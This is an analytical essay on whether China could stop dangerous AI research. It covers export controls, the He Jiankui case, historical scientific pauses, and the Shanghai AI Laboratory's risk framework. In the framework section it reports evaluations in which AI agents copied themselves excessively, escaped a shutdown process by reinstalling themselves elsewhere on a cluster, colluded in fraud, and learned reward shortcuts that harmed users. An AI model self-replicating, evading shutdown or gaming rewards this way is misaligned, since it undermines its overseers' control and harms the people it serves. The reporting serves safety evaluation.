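On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft also covers solar power and biomedicine. The ministries had last revised the catalogue in July 2025, when they added battery technology (CSET, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025).

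The draft would forbid exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code. It would also forbid exports of the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of advanced agents for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. For other large models, exporters would need a licence if a model met any one of three conditions, according to the Chinese magazine 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026):

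- training it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank among the world's top ten

The first two conditions would not cover the institutes' known models. Training BAAI's Emu3.5 took about a fiftieth of the required compute, and the Shanghai laboratory's Intern-S1-Pro has about half the required number of parameters. Small laboratories are more likely to meet the conditions for agents. One covers software that coordinates at least 60 agents at once, and another covers agents that can choose among at least 200 outside tools, both with high accuracy. A university group could write such software around an existing model without training anything.

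Research already published in papers or released as open source would be exempt. The ministry also promised to license open-source releases of AI technology automatically, more or less as soon as the developer applies, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but installing a restricted model on computers abroad would generally count as an export.

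This is a weaker protection than the American fundamental research exclusion, which also covers unpublished results that researchers intend to publish. In China, a laboratory about to release a restricted model would have to apply first, even if approval was automatic. The ministry would learn about the release in advance, and could later stop approving applications automatically. In its explanation, the ministry does not make clear whether a researcher would need a licence to send a new paper to a foreign journal.

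The commerce ministry said that one of its aims was to keep AI under human control, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). But like Washington's letter to Anthropic, the controls would restrict transfers to foreigners, not domestic research. Export law would not stop a laboratory in Shanghai from developing malicious code generators, provided they stayed in China.

For now, exporters must register before they sell listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it. They judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to 第一财经's *对拟增列的技术实施出口前登记管理的主要考虑和具体要求是什么？* (2026). Public comments closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and no final list seems to have followed by early December.

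Officials had considered stronger measures. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that they had held private talks since June with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, and that one option discussed was keeping the most capable future models inside China. In July, however, heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing model weights. Officials may not have told them about the option yet, or the government may still have been undecided.

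### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

The best test of the Chinese state's control over its scientists is a case from biology. In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV use to enter human cells. A third child with edited genes was born the next year.

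Government rules from 2003 already banned fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction and barred scientists from implanting embryos used in research. But these were ministry rules with weak penalties, and they relied on hospitals and universities to notice violations.

Investigators from Guangdong Province reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had put together a team in 2016 and forged an ethics approval. He recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. Since people with HIV could not legally use assisted reproduction, he had other men take the blood tests in their place. His university said he had been on unpaid leave since February 2018 and that it had known nothing about the experiment.

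The investigators also said that He Jiankui had raised the money himself to avoid supervision. The American health news site STAT found documents that named the national science ministry, a Shenzhen government commission and the university as sources of funding. The documents do not prove that public money paid for the embryo work, and the institutions may not have known what He was doing. If they did pay for part of it, they failed to notice how their money was being used.

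A foreign journalist, Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review*, exposed the trial after finding an entry for it in a Chinese public registry. He published the story just before He Jiankui planned to present his work at a conference in Hong Kong. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published an article praising the experiment as a breakthrough and then deleted it.

Within a week, the science ministry had ordered He's team to stop. The university dismissed him in January 2019, and that December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The health authorities banned He for life from work in reproductive medicine.

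China's leadership approved a national science ethics committee in 2019. Since March 2021, it has been a crime under Chinese law to implant a gene-edited human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The 2023 ethics measures put basic research on changing the genes of human embryos on the high-risk list, and they list forging an approval as a violation.

These rules would make it much easier to punish another scientist who acted as He Jiankui did, but wouldn't necessarily make the violation easier to detect. Scientists still have to apply for review, and someone still has to notice if an approval is fake. He Jiankui needed patients, embryologists and a hospital, so dozens of people could have reported him. The Shanghai team in the example above would need only a few colleagues and some GPUs. He also wanted to announce the births that resulted from his experiment, and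 an AI experiment doesn't produce a birth to announce.

### Why China could stop an institute quickly

Ethics review and research exemptions would matter little if the central government already knew about a project and had decided to end it. A state-backed institute has one director, one payroll and a computing cluster large enough for inspectors to find. If officials ordered it to stop a training run on 1,000 chips, they could use its electricity meter to check the same day whether it had complied.

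On 11 January 2020 the team of Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, released the first genome of the new coronavirus without official permission. Chinese authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day, the *South China Morning Post* later reported. That spring CNN found notices on university websites that required central government approval for papers on the virus's origin.

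The officials were probably more concerned with controlling information than with safety, so their actions were not an example of holding back dangerous research. They are still strong evidence that the state can close a laboratory overnight and control what universities publish. But that power was limited in this case because the genome was already online and scientists abroad were using it to design tests and vaccines.

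The state can also reach AI developers who have left the country. Manus, known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters and main staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. According to 南风窗, Chinese agencies began an investigation within two weeks, the state planning agency banned the purchase in April 2026, and Manus declared the deal over in August. Few governments could have undone the sale of a company based abroad. But the dispute was about ownership, and ending the deal took eight months, so the case is better evidence of the state's reach than of its speed.

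A government can also act faster when it does not need to win in court. Harvard recovered its frozen grants with a judge's help, and Anthropic's customers could at least sue over the June letter, but BAAI's director would have no comparable way to resist the Chinese government.

### Why the order might come too late

The leadership would first have to learn about the danger, and much of the system depends on laboratories reporting on themselves. The project leader assesses the risk, the institute's committee approves the work, and the institute investigates violations by its staff. The committee is supposed to be independent, but the institute pays for the committee's office and staff. Committee members might hesitate to stop a project that the director considers essential.

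Local governments have reasons to overlook risky research. Graylin found that regional leaders are assessed on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A breakthrough at the Shanghai AI Laboratory would count as innovation, but cancelling an experiment would not improve a city official's assessment unless people learned that it had prevented an accident. Shanghai was paying researchers to work on self-evolving models as recently as 2025.

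Responsibility in Beijing is also divided. Sheehan describes the Cyberspace Administration as the main regulator of AI models, while the industry ministry leads on AI ethics review and the science ministry advises on the long-term direction of research. The state planning agency apparently coordinates all of them, but the government has never announced this role, and Sheehan cannot tell how well the coordination works. An official who receives a warning about a dangerous experiment could reasonably assume that another agency is responsible. That assumption would delay the first response more than the final order, because the top leadership can overrule any of these agencies.

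Regulators may also be focused on other risks. People close to them told Graylin that "safety" mostly meant security and control of information, and that the risk of losing control of AI got little attention. Sheehan, who is more optimistic, writes that over the past two years the Cyberspace Administration and its subordinate bodies have begun to address cyberattacks, risky agents and the loss of human control, and are turning these concerns into technical standards. Both accounts can be true, because standards bodies often work on a problem years before inspectors enforce anything. If Sheehan is right about the trend, the high-risk list may eventually include more of the research that worries AI safety experts.

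The Shanghai AI Laboratory understands frontier models well enough to examine them. It tests other developers' models and studies AI safety, but it also depends on government support and trains competing models, which it could not easily check independently. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand access to a company's unreleased model.

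Independent criticism is scarce elsewhere too. All Chinese professional associations must register with the government and answer to a Party or government body, as the translators explain in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. Journalists also need permission to work and can lose it. Researchers who saw a colleague take a serious risk could report it to their institution or the authorities, but they would find it hard to warn the public if neither acted.

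Foreigners have exposed some of the problems that this system missed. Regalado revealed He's experiment, and Nicholas Carlini, an American researcher at Google, discovered the plagiarism in BAAI's review of large models in 2022. They were able to because He had entered his trial in a public registry and BAAI had posted its review online. If Beijing told its institutes to publish less, outsiders would have fewer chances to notice such problems.

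## When scientists restrain themselves or warn the public

The outsiders who exposed He Jiankui's experiment and BAAI's plagiarism could only report work that was already finished. Researchers inside a laboratory can object earlier, and occasionally a whole field has agreed to stop a line of research before anyone ordered it to.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

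In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter on behalf of a National Academy of Sciences committee. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: adding genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins to bacteria that lacked them, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method a year earlier and were among those best able to do the experiments.

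About 140 people, some of them from the Soviet Union, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and to avoid a few experiments. In June 1976 NIH turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded. Berg later wrote that scientists had universally observed the pause.

Several things helped them. Few laboratories had the skills, and Cohen could ask anyone who wanted his plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, to promise not to use it for certain experiments. The pause also lasted only seven months, so it ended nobody's career. Compliance became harder when laboratories were competing. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet approved. The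 team later said it had destroyed the material.

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet government was then building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and having Soviet scientists at the conference neither revealed nor stopped it. A promise from Chinese or American academics today would be just as poor a guide to what a military laboratory was doing.

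### The warning about mirror bacteria

Thirty-eight scientists warned in the journal *Science* in December 2024 about mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from amino acids of one "handedness" and their DNA from sugars of the other. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

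The group included researchers in the United States, Europe and China. One of its leaders, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal. The scientists asked colleagues not to build mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They did not oppose work on individual mirror molecules, some of which could make long-lasting drugs.

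Even here, scientists disagree about where to stop. Ting Zhu, whose group at Westlake University in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued against restricting such research. But the warning came at a good time, because no company depended on selling mirror bacteria and the scientists who issued it thought such bacteria were at least a decade away.

### What AI researchers lack

The nearest equivalent in AI was an open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. No leading company announced a pause.

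Most of the signers had no such training run to stop. Berg could postpone his own experiment, and Cohen could set conditions for sharing his plasmid, but a professor with four GPUs can withhold nothing that OpenAI needs. The directors of BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are somewhat closer to Berg's position, because their staff train large models.

The number of laboratories also matters. Suppose that each one has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is safe, and that they all decide independently. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

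1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of laboratories. With ten laboratories it is about 10%, and with 500 it is about 99%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Real laboratories talk to each other, so a shared rule to wait until colleagues agree can bring the risk down a lot. Asilomar gave biologists a rule of that sort. AI researchers have none, and since companies pay for most frontier work, no funder could do for them what NIH did for biology in 1976.

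### Freedom to refuse and freedom to continue

Academic freedom should make restraint easier in some ways. A professor with a secure job can study a danger that a sponsor would rather ignore, publish the result and turn down work that seems wrong. In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because it had opened a laboratory with an arms manufacturer. They ended the boycott within days, after KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could talk about AI's dangers without worrying about the effect on the company.

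However, the same freedom protects colleagues who disagree. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a popular program for recognising objects in images, while he was a doctoral student at the University of Washington. In February 2020 he said he had stopped computer vision research because of its military uses and threat to privacy. Two months later, other researchers released YOLOv4.

Redmon's decision kept him from contributing to work he objected to but did not noticeably slow the field. The KAIST boycott worked better because it targeted one institution that cared about its reputation and could keep a promise. Independent scholars seem much better at discovering and publicising a danger than at keeping everyone else away from it, though a government that wanted to act would need their warnings.

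### Surveys of researchers

A field-wide pause would be easier if most researchers wanted one. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally.

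| Preferred rate of progress | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

About 35% wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster. The assumption about all projects matters because it removes the fear of falling behind a rival. Some who wanted a slower pace might still refuse to slow down alone. Only about 15% of the people contacted responded, and these figures combine all countries, so they do not show whether Americans and Chinese differed.

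Researchers are more supportive of milder measures. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 and found that a clear majority favoured checking papers for possible harms before publication.

In the best-known Chinese poll on a pause, a centre that Zeng Yi runs asked 566 people across China about the open letter soon after it appeared. About 27% supported a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, while 91% wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public services. Neither this poll nor the AI Impacts survey suggests that a majority was ready to stop. The two results can't show which country's scientists are more cautious, because the people polled in China were not a representative sample of AI researchers and the questions differed.

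### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has made the most detailed attempt by a Chinese state-backed institute to say when AI work should stop. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework starts from the idea that safety should improve in step with capability, which the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, calls the 45-degree law.

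The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark outcomes that nobody should accept. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it routinely and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend "development and/or deployment" until it has dealt with the risk.

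The laboratory tested 18 models from seven companies against these lines and reported the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Solving hacking puzzles and attacking systems without help | All green |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Correcting laboratory protocols, and dangerous knowledge | Could not rule out yellow for most models |
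| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and other models | Most yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure and deliberately doing badly on tests | Most green, several yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during development | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, several yellow |
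| Collusion | Groups of AI agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, so the framework did not require anyone to stop. The laboratory did warn that newer models were getting lower safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

The self-replication test shows how it decided on a zone. An AI agent ran as an online service on a cluster and had to keep the service working when too many requests arrived. The agent could start more copies of itself, but nobody told it to. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b copied itself in every run and always made far more copies than it needed. The smaller Qwen-2.5-7b never managed to make one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 completed the task every time without making too many.

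The laboratory combined such results into a safety score and proposed 0.4 as the yellow line. It named Qwen-2.5-72b and Qwen3-32b among the models that scored below it. The report's summary puts only "certain reasoning models" in the yellow zone, but its own list classifies Qwen-2.5-72b as a standard model. System administrators normally add copies of a busy service, so the result is better evidence that some models use resources carelessly than that they are trying to escape.

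In the collusion test, ten fraudulent agents tried to trick 100 others on a simulated social network. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 cheated 41% of the others out of money. That fell to 17% when the laboratory stopped the fraudsters from cooperating.

### Later results and the missing stop

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven areas in February. It listed 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, and concluded that current risks were manageable. The overview table in the 2025 report gave almost every test a zone, but the new table has no zone column, which makes it harder to tell whether models have moved closer to a red line.

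A new self-replication test put the agent under threat by having an automatic process repeatedly shut down copies of its service. The agent could solve the problem permanently only by setting itself up separately elsewhere on the cluster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of runs and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%, while most of the other models never succeeded. But the agent had instructions to keep the service available whatever happened, so escaping was the correct solution. The published results also cover only models from the 2025 list, not the 13 newer ones.

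The findings on agents that build up their own memories and tools are more worrying. As these agents gained experience, they learned shortcuts that scored well but harmed the people they were supposed to serve, and they reused unsafe tools they had written earlier. Reminding them about safety helped only a little. In April 2025 the laboratory had helped Shanghai invite proposals for models that keep learning and improving after training. Its own staff have now published evidence that this kind of work can go wrong, but neither the laboratory nor the city is known to have ended a project because of it.

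There are several reasons to doubt that a red line would stop much. The phrase "development and/or deployment" would let a developer keep improving a model while withholding it from the public. The red line for self-replication is widespread, critical disruption of digital infrastructure. The laboratory says it cannot test for this in a closed environment and would need outside experts to judge it. The laboratory could suspend its own work but not work at Alibaba or Anthropic, and neither list of tested models includes one from its Intern series.

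Others have continued the testing. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced that the organisation's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia's thresholds may differ from the laboratory's, but the announcement suggests that "manageable" is out of date. In November, Concordia and Zhipu, now called Z.AI, published guidelines for open models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Z.AI trains large models and publishes their weights, so it has more work of its own that it could stop than most of the scientists who sign warnings.

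American academics contribute to this work mainly by building tests that others can use. The Shanghai laboratory's hacking puzzles come from CyBench, which a team at Stanford created. A university group usually lacks the staff to test 18 models for seven dangers, but it can criticise any of them without having a competing model to protect.

### The scientists' dialogues

Chinese and Western scientists have also issued joint warnings through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in England in October 2023. The main conveners include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

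BAAI helped host the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, and its chairman Huang Tiejun signed the statement. The signers proposed red lines for AI systems. A system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power improperly, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its developers about its abilities. All of these except power-seeking reappear almost directly as risk areas in the Shanghai framework.

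The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), those who signed its statement warned that some systems already showed an ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They wanted developers to provide evidence of safety before going further, and governments to agree on verifiable red lines. The signers included Hinton, Yao, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Dan Hendrycks of the American Center for AI Safety, and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

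American and Chinese academics often sign the same documents. In October 2025 both Russell and Yao backed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Such a ban goes well beyond a six-month pause. But these statements call for action by governments and companies, and none commits its signers to give up experiments of their own, as the 1974 letter did.

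### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent them abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of it. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, tests models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, mostly serves industry and has had little to do with AI safety.

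The association calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American government institutes that test advanced models. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no testing role, budget or staff of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time employees and £50 million a year. The association had a Tsinghua phone number and address, and its website was only in English. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

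Sheehan writes that in 2024, when the United States was about to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, foreign contacts told China it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about safety used the opportunity to lobby the government. Agencies competed to own the new body, and the government avoided choosing a winner by settling on an association of existing institutions.

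Huo Fupeng, an official at the state planning agency, said publicly in July 2025 that the association had government support. Sheehan was told that the association comes under that agency, but he is unsure whether it has any power beyond that of its members. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it could order a laboratory to stop.

It has helped promote voluntary promises. At its session of the Shanghai AI conference that July, organisers released a new version of safety commitments that 22 Chinese companies had signed by then. The companies promise, among other things, to test for risks, but the descriptions of how they do so are fairly general. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed an international pledge on safety frameworks in Seoul had fulfilled it, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

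The association may already be losing its role as China's main vehicle for AI safety diplomacy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that it will be replaced by a planned world AI organisation, which China proposed in 2025 and hoped to base in Shanghai.

### Independent judgement and official permission

Instructions from Beijing, which American officials might suspect, are unlikely to fully explain why Chinese scientists warn about AI, given the order of events. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese experts' concerns about catastrophic risk to the late 2010s, when officials were mainly worried about political content. Zeng Yi and others signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Party leadership called for an AI safety supervision system.

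Official documents have since moved closer to the scientists' position. TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, warned in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) that AI was beginning to improve itself and might develop beyond people's ability to predict or control it. The framework also calls innovation the first priority. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the internet regulator guided the previous edition, whose acknowledgments include leading research laboratories. Scientists at these laboratories who agree with the official line may therefore have helped to write it.

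The warnings are also safe to give, because a scientist who says that AI in general is dangerous is not accusing any official of a mistake. In 2024, a few weeks after Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise, Yao told an official conference in Shanghai that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing. Zheng Nanning, a former university president, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and spoke publicly about self-improving AI three months later.

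A better test of independence is whether these scientists criticise anyone influential at home. The Shanghai laboratory did to some extent. It called DeepSeek-R1 the most dangerous model in its fraud test six months after the model made DeepSeek a source of national pride, and it compared Alibaba's models unfavourably with Anthropic's. A laboratory that only wanted to please Beijing would probably have left those results out. But it did not publish comparable results for its own models or say that Shanghai should stop funding self-improving models.

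In other cases, national interest seems to be the motive. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced the association in Paris, argued there against Bengio's worries about open-weight models, which are China's strongest products. She may have been sincere, since openness helps outsiders find faults. A sponsor can influence an American professor too, but the professor is freer to attack the government and the company by name.

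Yao and Zeng are probably sincere in their concern about AI, since they believed in the danger before it was useful to say so. The state seems to let them speak because their views suit its wish for a larger role in AI diplomacy. If their views stopped serving that aim, they would probably keep them but have fewer chances to express them.

### BAAI and the association as channels to Washington

Scientists with real concerns and official connections could still be useful to both governments. Before the 2025 Shanghai conference, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Few American officials could have arranged as easily to meet him and discuss the loss of control over AI.

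However, such scientists cannot make promises for China. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Sheehan advises the American side to talk to China's internet regulator about testing models and to its state planning agency about AI policy as a whole. He finds that the Chinese people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and that those with power often have little experience talking to foreigners. A scientist can usefully explain to both groups what a test result means, but only officials could commit to stopping a training run.

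BAAI's place on the Entity List makes it a particularly awkward go-between. The listing does not forbid an American professor to attend a meeting with BAAI's staff or discuss published research, but Singer and colleagues expect it to create further barriers, and a university lawyer may well advise the professor not to attend. Other countries have had fewer difficulties. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so its developers can fix the problem.

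The listing matters most for information that is too dangerous to publish, which is also the information that would help most. Americans can freely share a published benchmark with BAAI, but researchers have good reason not to publish a test that reveals how to make a pathogen more dangerous, or a new way around a model's safeguards. If such material counts as controlled technology, an American laboratory could need a licence to send it to BAAI, even to warn it about a danger both countries wanted to avoid. Tsinghua or another member of the association might be an easier partner, as might Zeng's own safety institute in Beijing, which produced *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). But an American who sent a secret test to any of them would have to assume that the Chinese government could read it too.
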